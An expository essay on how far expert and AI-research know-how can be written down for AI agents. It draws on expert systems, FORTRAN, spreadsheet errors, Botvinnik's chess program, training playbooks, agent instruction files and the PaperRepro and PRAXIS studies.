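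*Bacteroides* are bacteria that commonly live in the gut, and "gram-negative" describes how an organism reacts to a laboratory stain. The laboratory can supply most of the conditions, but the doctor has to judge where the organism entered the body. The 0.9 is also a doctor's judgement. The person entering the rule typed 9 when the program prompted for the certainty of the conclusion on a scale of 1 to 10.

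MYCIN's builders had assumed that experts could write each rule without looking at the others. But some experts found it hard to choose a number for how strongly a rule's evidence supported its conclusion without comparing it with the evidence in similar rules. The rule for identifying *Bacteroides* also leaves out the reason for its conclusion. A doctor who knows that these bacteria live in the gut can see why the gut matters, but the program only checks whether the rule's conditions hold.

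Edward Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford developed several of these systems, thought the bottleneck could be overcome. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but that a second person, or sometimes the expert, could uncover this private knowledge by working carefully through many specific cases.

His example was PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests. Engineers used 100 cases to extract 55 rules from a specialist, and no textbook at the time contained those rules. The program's wrong diagnoses helped to expose gaps in the rules, which sometimes surprised the specialist. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than ten person-weeks of the engineers'. On 150 other cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and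 on how close a match the researchers required.

MYCIN faced a stricter test in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). The program, five Stanford specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment for ten difficult meningitis cases, working from written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student.

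The best of the Stanford specialists scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. Because the test had only ten cases, it is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. The team also used published cases and hundreds of hospital records, so the interviews alone don't explain MYCIN's score. A person had already examined each patient and written up the findings, so MYCIN's rules did not have to include the skill of noticing them.

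### Why XCON became expensive

XCON, originally called R1, worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Much of what it needed was ordinary product information, such as which components were compatible. DEC had failed to write a conventional program for the job before it brought in the computer scientist John McDermott. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to the university lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

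But DEC's products kept changing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway and colleagues, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or around twelve per working day. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback to emerge once the system was in use. A rule could act whenever its conditions held, so anyone who changed one had to consider how it would interact with the rest. DEC developed a new rule language and began writing a successor to XCON that it hoped would be easier to maintain.

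XCON therefore had a different problem from the surgeons. People could state the knowledge it used, but DEC had to pay them to keep restating it.

### How much careful questioning recovers

The surgical studies also give grounds for optimism, because interviewers can draw out a lot that experts omit when describing a procedure freely. In the cricothyrotomy study, prompts raised the share of items that surgeons described from 44% to 66%. A third of the list was still missing, but other experts may supply some of what one leaves out. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a review of training studies, found that all seven articles that reported how they drew out expert knowledge used interviews with more than one expert.

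The longer lists do seem to help learners, which suggests that the extra items matter. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in which teaching based on cognitive task analysis had an effect size of 0.87. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average learner taught this way did better than about 80% of the comparison group. Some of the surgical evidence is weaker because five of the studies in the surgery review had no control group. Trainees in those studies knew more about a procedure after such training, but ordinary teaching might have worked as well.

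Recovering this knowledge takes time. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing colonoscopy, and cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. An AI developer who expects to specify a familiar task in an afternoon may be considering only the parts that come to mind unprompted.

### When researchers specify their own work

An AI researcher who writes instructions for an agent is both the expert and the knowledge engineer. The chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik was both when he tried to program his own way of playing. Combining the roles avoids much misunderstanding. *Knowledge Engineering* notes that early AI programmers could act as their own experts for many games, puzzles and mathematical problems, but that writing large amounts of expert judgement directly into a program was risky when the programmer and the specialist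 were different people. However, a researcher working alone has no outsider asking them the obvious questions.

Familiarity with the work should help a researcher most with facts she has recently had to think about, such as which machines are unreliable or what a new test fails to measure, and least with steps that have become automatic. An engineer who has read thousands of loss curves might write "stop the run if the loss keeps rising" and leave out the checks she makes in the few seconds before deciding. The instruction will look complete to her because she supplies the missing checks as she reads it. A colleague who learned the job last year might write a better instruction because he still has to think about each check.

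Steps become automatic through repetition, so this problem should be worse for reading logs and tracing bugs, which researchers do constantly, than for choosing projects, which they do rarely and usually discuss with colleagues first. When researchers explain how they chose a project, the greater danger is that they sincerely give reasons that did not determine the choice, as Nisbett and Wilson described.

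Feigenbaum's method of working through specific cases suits the automatic skills better. A company could show an agent the logs of old training runs, ask which runs it would have stopped, and have the engineer object whenever it chose wrongly. Her objections would reveal checks she had not thought to write down. The method needs many cases with known answers, and these accumulate slowly when the skill is choosing research projects.

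## When practitioners automated their own work, how well did it go?

Programmers automated a large part of their own work in the 1950s, after many of them had concluded that it couldn't be done. A program at that time was a long list of machine instructions for small steps, such as adding two numbers or storing a result. John Backus recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that programmers regarded writing these lists as a creative art that needed human inventiveness. Their experience supported this view, because most of the "automatic programming" systems they had tried made the computer five or ten times slower. People now say much the same about research skill.

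### FORTRAN

Backus, a mathematician at IBM, proposed a better system in late 1953, partly because he estimated that programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer. His team had to produce a *compiler*, a program that translates formulas and simple commands into machine instructions. The team included a crystallographer and an employee of United Aircraft, one of the companies that would use the compiler. Another member, Robert Nelson, had joined IBM to do technical typing and ended up designing one of the most sophisticated parts of the compiler.

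*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) gives the example of solving a quadratic equation. The programmer types one line that looks much like the textbook formula. The quantity B/2 appears twice in the formula, but the compiler produces instructions that calculate it only once. The instructions also square B/2 with a single multiplication instead of using the slower general routine for raising numbers to a power. A careful programmer writing the instructions by hand would have used both tricks.

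Other parts of the compiler worked differently from programmers. The IBM 704 had three index registers, small stores that helped the machine keep its place in a list of numbers. Deciding what to keep in them at each moment was one of the fiddly jobs that made hand coding slow. The compiler first produced instructions for an imaginary machine with unlimited registers. It then simulated running the program, making random choices at each branch, to estimate how often each part would run. Finally, it assigned the three real registers so that few transfers were needed between them and main memory. Backus recalled that the team was often astonished by the results, which were efficient but included changes they "would not have thought to make as programmers".

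The 1957 paper describes one programmer who took a one-day course, then wrote a 47-statement FORTRAN program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer found and corrected one mistake, and estimated that coding by hand might have taken three days. Backus and colleagues warned that a single case chosen by a system's inventors is seldom a good measure of the system's usefulness.

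Backus (1958) gave broader figures in *Automatic Programming*, a year after release. On average one statement produced seven instructions, a third of the ratio in the showcase job, although the average leaves out library routines and the two counts may not be quite comparable. The best cost records came from a company that wrote programs under contract. Its cost per debugged instruction fell to about a quarter of the earlier figure, and users found that the programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones. Programming and debugging had made up half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so if other costs stayed the same, the total fell by roughly 38% to 56%.

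Backus and Heising (1964), in *FORTRAN*, explain that compiled programs compared well in speed with hand-coded ones as long as the user wrote loops in the standard way and didn't put wasted steps into the original program. Even so, by 1958 more than half of the instructions for some 66 machines came from FORTRAN.

The team's inside knowledge did not help them predict how hard the job would be. In late 1954 they told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and they kept giving that estimate until they finished more than two years later. They had also written that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", so the first version did little to help users find errors.

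FORTRAN also left some work to people, who still had to choose the mathematical method and judge whether the answer made sense. Backus and colleagues observed that drawing up the general plan was often a small job compared with coding it. Owen's interviewees likewise said that choosing a research idea takes little of their time.

### Chip designers and their software

In the 1970s, electronic engineers followed the programmers in automating their own work. Laurence Nagel, a graduate student at Berkeley, developed the circuit simulator SPICE under Donald Pederson, building on a program that began as a class project there. An engineer describes a circuit as a list of components and connections, and SPICE calculates the voltage at every point over time. It relies on physical laws that every electrical engineer learns. For example, the currents flowing into any junction must equal the currents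 flowing out, and each type of transistor has equations that relate its current to its voltages. SPICE solves all of these together, one small time step after another. Engineers could check its results by building the circuit and measuring it, and SPICE became a standard tool.

SPICE automated the testing of a design but left the designing to the engineer. In the 1980s, *logic synthesis* automated part of the design work for digital circuits. Designers had been drawing diagrams of logic gates, the small circuits that compute functions such as AND and NOT. With logic synthesis, they wrote down what the circuit should compute, and a program worked out the gates. Groups at IBM and General Electric built early systems, and engineers from the General Electric group later founded Synopsys, which commercialized the method.

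Some of these systems contained designers' tricks in the form of rules, much as MYCIN contained doctors' rules. One simple rule replaces two NOT gates in a row with a wire, because the gates cancel out. Anyone can prove that this rule never changes what the circuit computes, whereas a doctor who attached a certainty of 0.9 to a diagnosis could not prove that the number was right. If a designer remembered a trick wrongly, the software could show that the old and new circuits gave different outputs.

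Engineers went on designing analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound, largely by hand for decades after their digital colleagues had stopped drawing logic gates. This was so even though the same profession designs both kinds of circuit and analogue designs can be tested in SPICE, a circuit simulator. An analogue designer has to trade off gain, noise, power, size and sensitivity to small manufacturing flaws, and nobody writes all of those preferences into the specification. An experienced engineer may therefore reject a circuit that meets every listed requirement in simulation, for a reason that was never listed.

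### Scientists who built their own instruments

In 1976, von Hippel published a study of who invented 111 improvements to four kinds of scientific instrument, including the electron microscope and the nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, which is used to identify molecules. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Innovation by users*, users made about 80% of the most important instrument innovations. In these cases, a scientist who needed the improvement typically invented it, built a prototype and used it before any manufacturer was involved.

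One such improvement dealt with uneven magnetic fields. If the field in an NMR spectrometer varies slightly from place to place, the sharp lines in the reading blur together. In 1954 the physicist Felix Bloch proposed spinning the sample so that each part would be exposed to the average field. Anyone could tell whether this worked by checking if the lines became sharper.

BBVA OpenMind lists similar findings for other industries. User firms developed nearly all of the most important innovations in oil refining and most of the major ones in semiconductor processing. These studies are the only ones here that count many cases instead of describing one, but they are less directly about automation, since a better instrument may let a scientist measure something new without replacing any work. Von Hippel's sample also included only improvements that reached the market, so it can show who developed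 the successful devices but not how often a scientist's home-made device went unused.

### Spreadsheets

Far more people have automated their own work with spreadsheets than with compilers or chip software. An accountant who used to recalculate a budget by hand can type the formulas once, without explaining her work to a programmer, and the program redoes the sums whenever a number changes. If the insider argument is right, this should go very well, and in terms of how much people have automated, it has. One study of the energy company Enron found 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas, containing more than 20 million formula cells in total.

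However, many of the answers are wrong. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, combined the results of close inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use. The inspectors, who usually spent several days on each spreadsheet, found errors in 94% of them. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells.

A small error rate matters because most formulas depend on others. If each formula has a probability *e* of being wrong, and a final result depends on *n* separately written formulas, the probability that at least one is wrong is

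1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

This assumes that errors occur independently. At Panko's error rate of 3.9%, a result that depends on 25 formulas has a 63% chance of including an error, and one that depends on 100 has a 98% chance.

These figures may overstate how common serious errors are. Commercial auditing firms inspected 75 of the 85 spreadsheets, and the clients who hired them may have had the most complicated spreadsheets or the most doubts about them. Some of the errors may have been too small to affect a decision. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* also questions how far laboratory results apply to ordinary offices, where nobody had observed people closely enough to see them make mistakes as they built spreadsheets. Panko cites one field study that found errors in only 0.9% of cells, although its inspectors spent little more than three hours on each spreadsheet. Even at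 that rate, a result that depends on 100 formulas would have about a 60% chance of including an error.

Professional programmers seem to be no more accurate than spreadsheet developers as they write, but they do more to find and fix their errors afterwards. Large collections of code inspections found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. Software companies in one survey spent 27% to 34% of their development resources on testing, and developers remove roughly 90% of the errors before a program is delivered. Spreadsheets are rarely inspected in detail. When Panko asked spreadsheet developers whether they spent 20% to 40% of their time on testing, they typically replied that this would be crazy.

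Knowing the work did little to prevent mistakes. In one experiment, 45% of the errors were in logic, which included misunderstandings of the subject as well as of the mathematics. In another, participants had to work out the cost of building a wall with crews of two who worked three eight-hour days. Many left out the number of workers, days or hours, although the instructions stated all three. Surgeons who skipped steps while teaching made a similar mistake.

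Checking alone doesn't fix this. When experienced spreadsheet developers searched for 14 planted errors, nobody found all of them, and each of the seven hardest errors was found by fewer than 40% of the developers. In one of Panko's own experiments, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. Programmers can often test a program on a case with a known answer, but people usually build a spreadsheet to work out an answer that nobody knows yet.

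### Botvinnik's chess program

Mikhail Botvinnik was world chess champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963 and had trained as an electrical engineer, so he was probably as well qualified as anyone to automate his own skill. From the 1960s until his death in 1995, he worked with programmers on software meant to choose moves as a master does. The best known of these programs was PIONEER.

Botvinnik thought that masters consider very few moves because they look for a target first. In his method, the program picked an enemy piece to attack and traced the paths its own pieces could take to reach it within a few moves. It then added the opponent's ways of blocking those paths, and ways to counter the blocks. It ignored moves that had no bearing on any path. In principle, this would let a slow computer search far ahead along the few lines that mattered.

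PIONEER solved some difficult composed endgames but never became a competitive player. Meanwhile, programs that searched huge numbers of moves using fairly crude chess knowledge kept improving. In 1974 one of them, the Soviet program Kaissa, won the first World Computer Chess Championship.

Botvinnik's account of his own thinking may have been accurate but incomplete. A method that discards most moves needs to be very good at recognising the ones to keep, and a master does much of that by recognising patterns at a glance. Chess provides a clear test, since a program wins, draws or loses, but a loss after forty moves doesn't identify the rule that was at fault. The experiment also wasn't clean, because his team had poor access to computers, and better machines might have taken the idea further.

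### Speech recognition and the bitter lesson

In speech recognition, people who knew less about the subject overtook the specialists. In the early 1970s many researchers tried to build in what linguists and phoneticians knew about speech sounds and grammar. Frederick Jelinek, who had studied information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels, led a group at IBM that took a different approach. The group treated speech as a garbled message and asked which sequence of words most probably lay behind it. Given a recording *A*, the program looks for the words *W* with the largest value of

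P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, which the group estimated from recordings with transcripts. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words, which the group estimated largely by counting how often each word followed the previous two in a large collection of text.

Suppose a speaker says "I bought two tickets". "Two" and "too" sound the same, so the recording alone can't show which word was meant. If "bought two tickets" appears 1,000 times as often in the text as "bought too tickets", the program will write "two", without needing a rule that numbers come before nouns. By the mid-1980s IBM had an experimental dictation system with a vocabulary of up to 20,000 words, although users had to pause after each word. Jelinek became known for the remark that his system improved whenever he fired a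 linguist. He probably never put it so neatly, and he later gave a talk titled "Some of my best friends are linguists".

Chess followed the same pattern. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Twenty years later, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself and beat the leading conventional chess program.

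Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalised from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a task into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but that progress eventually stalls. The breakthrough then comes from general methods, mainly search and learning, that improve as computing gets cheaper. He called the lesson bitter because the researchers' knowledge ends up mattering less than they had hoped.

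If Sutton is right, AI developers' knowledge of how they do research may matter less to automating it than both sides of the argument assume, because an AI system might find its own way of doing research. Critics usually object that people who knew the subject still did a great deal in his examples. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped tune Deep Blue's evaluation of positions and its opening moves. Jelinek's program needed human-typed transcripts and a pronunciation dictionary. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people also build knowledge into the design of learning programs. For instance, many image-recognition networks are structured to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture.

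AlphaZero is the hardest case for this objection because it used so little chess expertise. But people gave it the complete rules and a definition of winning, and it could play millions of practice games against itself. AI research has no comparable rulebook, and someone has to decide what counts as a good result before a program can learn to produce one. AI developers' inside knowledge could still be valuable for making that decision, even if their description of their own methods turned out to be useless.

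### What the successes had in common

| Case | Who built it | What they knew | How they checked it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN | Mostly programmers | Coding and the machine | Compared answers and running times | About a quarter of the cost, similar speed |
| Logic synthesis | Chip engineers | Gates and Boolean algebra | Compared the circuits' outputs | Replaced most hand-drawn gates |
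| Scientific instruments | Scientists who used them | What they needed to measure | Looked for better readings | Source of most major improvements |
| Spreadsheets | Office workers | Their own calculations | Mostly read them over | Very wide use, frequent errors |
| PIONEER | A chess champion and programmers | Chess at the highest level | Chess problems with known solutions | Never competitive |
| IBM speech recognition | Mainly engineers and mathematicians | Probability, little linguistics | Counted wrong words | Overtook methods based on rules |

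People tended to succeed when a task had a formal description and a machine could check the output, and to do badly when they tried to write down their judgement, but there were exceptions to both. FORTRAN and logic synthesis fit the pattern well. Botvinnik failed at chess even though it has exact rules and an unambiguous result. Spreadsheet formulas are also exact, but their totals can be wrong. MYCIN matched the specialists using rules that encoded doctors' judgement.

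The spreadsheet results suggest that the check has to be independent of the person who did the work. An accountant who rereads her own formulas relies on the same understanding that produced them, and Panko's figures suggest that she will miss many of the mistakes. A programmer, by contrast, can find unsuspected errors by comparing a compiled program with a hand-written one.

Botvinnik's difficulty suggests that it also matters whether practitioners describe the result they want or how to reach it. The FORTRAN team specified what a correct program had to do and let the compiler find arrangements of instructions, some of which surprised them. AlphaZero's developers specified what counted as a win. Botvinnik tried to specify how he thought, so his program depended on how completely he could describe it. MYCIN's builders also tried to specify how experts thought, but they could test the rules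 case by case and revise them with the experts.

Some AI research tasks closely resemble the FORTRAN case. If an agent has to make training code run faster without changing its output, a developer can state that goal exactly and a computer can check the result. If the task is to decide whether a small improvement will still help in a much larger model, a developer can say what success would look like, but checking it requires training the larger model. The main obstacle is then the cost of training, which insider knowledge doesn't reduce.

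This pattern rests on a handful of cases, which are far from a random sample because people write histories of projects that succeeded, or of failures by someone famous. If Botvinnik had been an ordinary club player, few people would know about his program. Backus describes some of the missing cases, the rival systems that made programmers so sceptical. Promoters claimed almost human abilities for these systems, but they were often clumsy and inefficient at clerical tasks. Programmers with the same inside knowledge of coding had built them too, and almost nobody remembers them.

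Nobody seems to have counted how often people start automating their own work and then give up. A company could do it by listing every internal tool its employees began in a given year, then checking two years later which ones anybody still used. Until someone does, the cases can suggest which conditions help insiders succeed, but not how often they succeed.

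## Can research skill be written down for AI agents to use?

*Codification* means turning know-how into a form that other people, or machines, can use without help from the person who had it. AI researchers have been trying for years to codify their craft for one another. Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023) wrote Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* because practitioners rarely documented the recipes they actually used. Engineers working on commercial problems rarely had time to generalise from them. Experts got far better results than less skilled people who used superficially similar methods, yet the experts readily admitted that some of what they did might not be well justified. The guide's five contributors did not see how many open questions their everyday practice contained until they tried to write it down.

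In 2022, Meta published the logbook of the training run for its language model OPT-175B. According to the web page *OPT-175B*, the 114-page logbook documents the engineers who took turns keeping the run going between November 2021 and January 2022. The page estimates that the training job was running for only 52% to 59% of that time. *OPT*, a summary of Meta's paper on the model, reports at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. A logbook records decisions that a paper leaves out, but a reader still has to work out which of them apply to another model on another cluster.

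Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is partly a guide and partly a history of the company's training runs. It includes a checklist to go through before starting a run, and discusses when to fix a fault during a run and when to start again. In one of its stories, a model was doing worse than expected after training on a trillion tokens (fragments of words). As the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains, the engineers had split the calculations within each layer among several processors. Each processor needed its own random seed, the number from which a program generates its random values, but they had all received the same one. The team had to restart the whole run, but the lesson fits in one line that an agent could easily follow.

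### What a written rule leaves open

Other advice is harder to apply, even when it includes a number. Google's *FAQ*, the part of the playbook on failed runs, recommends *gradient clipping* for runs that suddenly become unstable. After each batch of data, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each of the model's adjustable numbers moved slightly. The overall size of this list is its norm. A batch with an unusually large norm can cause an adjustment big enough to damage the model. Clipping sets a limit, λ. If a gradient *g* has a norm |*g*| above the limit, the program replaces it with

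*g*′ = λ × *g* / |*g*|

which has the same direction but a norm of exactly λ.

Google suggests recording the gradient norms during training and setting the limit λ at about their 90th percentile. Suppose nine-tenths of the recorded norms are below 1.5, so λ is 1.5. When a batch produces a norm of 30, the program divides that gradient by 20. A beginner or an agent can do this without any feel for training. The limit should not be lowered so far that the program clips more than half of the updates. At that point clipping is an indirect way of reducing the learning rate, and it is better to reduce the learning rate directly.

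The engineer still has to choose which part of the record to use, because norms can change during a run. Google says to adjust the limit if the 90th percentile "doesn't work", but she has to judge how long to wait before concluding that it hasn't. She also has to decide whether clipping is the right treatment. A norm of 30 might come from damaged data or a bug, which clipping would hide but not fix. Sometimes the solution is a longer warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually, but the length needed ranges from 100 steps for some models to more than 40,000 for others.

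She could write another rule for each of these decisions. Those rules would also need some interpretation, but each might prevent a few mistakes.

### How an instruction file works

An *instruction file*, also called a skill file or context file, is a guide that an AI agent reads before or during a task. It is usually plain text, so a researcher can write one without programming. It might contain commands for running tests, project conventions, warnings about known faults, and instructions on when to stop and ask.

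In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Yongjun Zhang (2026) describes 26 skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which together cover social-science research from the first idea to journal submission. Each skill has a workflow, reference documents and checklists. At five points in the full process, the agent must stop if its work falls below a minimum standard. One skill allows the agent to cite only works it has confirmed are in the researcher's own library, because a model's memory of references is unreliable. Writing such a rule requires knowledge of models' weaknesses as well as of research.

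A model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its *context*, the material it processes at one time. Agent software commonly loads a short general file at the start of every session. For more specialised files, it often loads only a name and a brief description, and the agent opens the rest if the description seems to fit the task. This leaves more room in the context for the work, but a file is no help if the agent doesn't recognise the situation the file covers.

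In this invented example, an engineer writes a file for an agent that watches training runs overnight:

Written instructions could, for example, tell an AI agent what to do when the training loss rises by more than 0.3 within 100 steps. The agent would first save the logs and the latest checkpoint (a stored copy of the model) before restarting anything. It would then check whether a machine failed in the last 500 steps, whether the gradient norm rose before the loss did, and whether the latest batches contain damaged text. If the loss returns to its old path within 1,000 steps, the agent would let the run continue and mention the jump in the morning report. If the text is damaged, it would go back to the last checkpoint before the jump and skip those batches. It would wake the engineer if neither applies, or if the same problem comes back.

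One night a machine fails and the run restarts from a checkpoint, but the restart sends the program back to the beginning of its data. The loss is slightly lower than before because the model is training again on text it has already learned, and the agent reports that all is well. The team loses two days of training. The engineer always checks the position in the data after a restart, but she does it so automatically that she never thought to mention it.

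She adds a line: "Also use this after any restart. Check that the data continue from where they stopped, and treat a sudden fall in the loss as a warning." She then tests the new version on logs from old runs, including harmless restarts, to see whether it causes false alarms. MYCIN's builders revised their rules in much the same way, but had to translate every correction into a formal rule.

An agent can also draft the revisions. Zhang describes one skill that monitors the others and rewrites their instructions, but Zhang does not measure whether the rewritten versions work better.

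Zhang also proposes a framework for deciding which tasks to delegate. It rates each task on its *codifiability*, meaning how far someone can break it into explicit steps, and on how much tacit knowledge it needs. Running a planned analysis is highly codifiable and needs little tacit knowledge, so Zhang would delegate it. Formulating a research question is hard to codify and needs a lot of tacit knowledge, so Zhang would let an agent assist but not decide. Most stages of research include both kinds of task. In the overnight example, an agent can calculate a percentile, but someone has to judge whether a doubtful run deserves another week of computing.

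The ratings are Zhang's own, and no experiment tests them. The two scales may also be measuring the same thing, since the less codifiable tasks on Zhang's list consistently need at least as much tacit knowledge as the others. A company deciding what to automate might learn more from rating how quickly someone can check each task's result.

### Recovering what papers leave out

People don't have to write every lesson themselves. Li and colleagues built PaperRepro to recover the unstated details that an agent needs to turn a published paper into working code. They count a detail as tacit if the agent can't determine it from the paper alone but can with additional material. The system uses different material for each of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge.

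For relational knowledge, the system looks at papers that the target paper cites and that have public code. A language model ranks them five times by how useful their code would be, and the system keeps the few that most consistently rank highest. It then sorts the components of the new program into those it can copy, those it must adapt and those it must write from scratch. In recommendation and time-series tasks, the system copied or adapted more than 70% of the code in its first draft.

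The agent gains what Li and colleagues call somatic knowledge by running the draft code and reading the errors and logs. It compares its output with the reference results, edits the code and tries again until the gap is small enough or it runs out of attempts.

For collective knowledge, the system groups papers with similar code and has the agent reproduce each of them. A language model then looks for recurring practices. The system keeps a practice only if it appears in at least about half of the group and improves results on a separate set of papers. Each entry resembles part of an instruction file, with a condition that triggers it, an action, a reason and a way to check that the action worked. On one recommendation task, the first round produced simple engineering rules and the third produced advice on simplifying the method's design.

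Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation, time series and learning from networks of connected data. They measured the gap between the official code's results and those of the agent's code. If the official code scores 0.80 and the agent's scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. Code that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for the best rival system, which used the same language model. Experts also rated PaperRepro's code higher, at 8.49 out of 10 compared with 6.23.

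Removing one part of the system at a time made the gap larger in every case:

| Version | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Without the analysis of related papers' code | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Without lessons from groups of papers | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Without the selection of related papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Without running and repairing the code | 49.55% | 52.33% |

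Running and repairing the code mattered most, but this may partly reflect the design of the test. The repair step is meant to close the gap with the reference results, and the final score measures nearly the same gap. This kind of repair needs a published result to aim for, which someone testing a new optimiser doesn't have. The test also can't show what share of the missing knowledge is recoverable, because its definition of tacit knowledge excludes anything the agent could not recover with all of its material.

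The lessons from groups of papers seem to be about the work rather than the quirks of one model. Li and colleagues used two models to compile the lessons and gave them to four models, and the average improvements ranged from 9.4% to 13.2%.

### Agents that don't notice what they lack

PaperRepro's agent can at least detect wrong results. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder situation, in which an agent writes part of a specialised program and has no correct answer to compare it with. Its main benchmark uses AI development projects, such as reinforcement learning software.

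An agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of the tasks. When Jiang and colleagues gave it all the existing code that a correct answer relied on, its success rate rose by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. They then had the agent explore each project and summarise what it had learned, much as a developer might ask an agent to draft its own instruction file. Adding these summaries improved the success rate by only 4.8% in relative terms.

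The agent failed one task because it didn't know two of the project's unwritten conventions. It had to set up a system that searches documents by converting queries and passages into lists of numbers and comparing them. The project put each query into a standard template before converting it, so the passages needed the same template, but this wasn't written anywhere in the project. The agent left the template out. It also missed a convention about making the language model available to other parts of the program. Its code ran without errors but failed every test.

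The agent never looked for either convention, and its written reasoning gave no sign that it suspected anything was missing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents do not recognise when they lack tacit knowledge, but they illustrate this with only one case, so it is unclear how often agents do notice. If they are right, an agent that has to decide whether to open a file will often not open it when it matters most.

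Their system, PRAXIS, gets around this by having the agent practise first and then showing it relevant lessons without being asked:

1. It removes the contents of some existing functions, the small units that make up a program, and asks the agent to rewrite them. It runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent any differences. The agent gets up to three rounds to correct its code, and sees the original if it still fails.
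2. The agent turns each difference into a lesson that states when it applies, what to do, what the evidence is and how reliable it seems, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The system attaches each lesson to the function it came from and, where relevant, to functions that exchange data with it.
4. Whenever the agent later opens or edits one of those functions, the system adds the lessons rated 0.7 or higher to what the agent sees.

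The system can also revise these ratings after real tasks. A lesson rated 0.80 rises to 0.84 if it contributes to a success and falls to 0.64 if the task fails, which is low enough that the system stops showing it. This can remove bad advice quickly, but it may also remove a good lesson because the agent made an unrelated mistake.

PRAXIS solved 32.06% of the tasks, compared with 27.48% for the best competing agent, which works out to 42 and 36 of the 131 tasks. Jiang and colleagues report a statistically significant difference only for a more lenient measure, the average share of tests that each answer passed. The gain over the same agent without written lessons was much larger, from 25 tasks to 42, but it was uneven. On the 53 reinforcement learning tasks, the number solved rose only from 10 to 12.

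Jiang and colleagues argue that reading code cannot recover tacit knowledge and that the agent has to practise. Their results only partly support this. When they replaced the practice stage with lessons extracted from the source code, the agent still solved 36 tasks, compared with 42 for the full system, so 11 of the 17 additional successes came without practice. The total also fell, from 42 to 37, when the agent had to search for lessons instead of being shown them automatically.

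The benefit also depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5.5 the success rate rose from 16.03% to 42.75%, but with Qwen3.6-Plus it rose only from 25.95% to 27.48%, a gain of two tasks. On a second benchmark, made up of bugs in scientific software, PRAXIS raised the share fixed from 27.2% to 31.2%.

Written lessons can also make an agent perform worse. Jiang and colleagues tested two other systems that learn from an agent's past attempts, using the same model and agent software. Trace2Skill, which turns the attempts into reusable skills, solved 25.19% of the tasks, compared with 19.08% for the agent without it. SWE-Exp, which stores past experience and retrieves whatever seems relevant, solved only 7.83%, fewer than the language model solved with no agent software. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to SWE-Exp not checking the quality of its lessons, and to the lessons being too general to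 capture a project's particular conventions. A hurried researcher could easily write an instruction file with the same faults.

### Was the knowledge tacit in the first place?

If "tacit" means impossible to state, then none of these systems captured tacit knowledge, because everything they captured could be written down. But a company can't learn from this definition how much of its researchers' unwritten knowledge is impossible to state.

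The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that people use the word "tacit" too freely. Much of the knowledge called tacit, they said, is unwritten only because writing it down would cost more than it is worth. In other cases, a group has learned a written source so thoroughly that its members no longer consult it, and an observer who sees no manual assumes that none exists. PaperRepro's results fit this second case quite well, since most of its first drafts came from code that other researchers had already published.

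If knowledge stays unwritten because writing it down takes too long, agents can make the effort worthwhile. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to write and test a guide to a cluster's faults, and the guide lasts a year before the cluster changes. Explaining the faults to a new colleague takes an hour, so with three new colleagues a year, writing the guide would waste her time. But if agents carry out 1,000 tasks on the cluster each year and the guide saves six minutes on each, it saves 100 hours. An agent that remembers nothing from its previous task needs the explanation every time. Agents can also help draft the guide, so it takes her less time to write. Companies that rely on agents therefore have good reason to write down things they used to leave to conversation.

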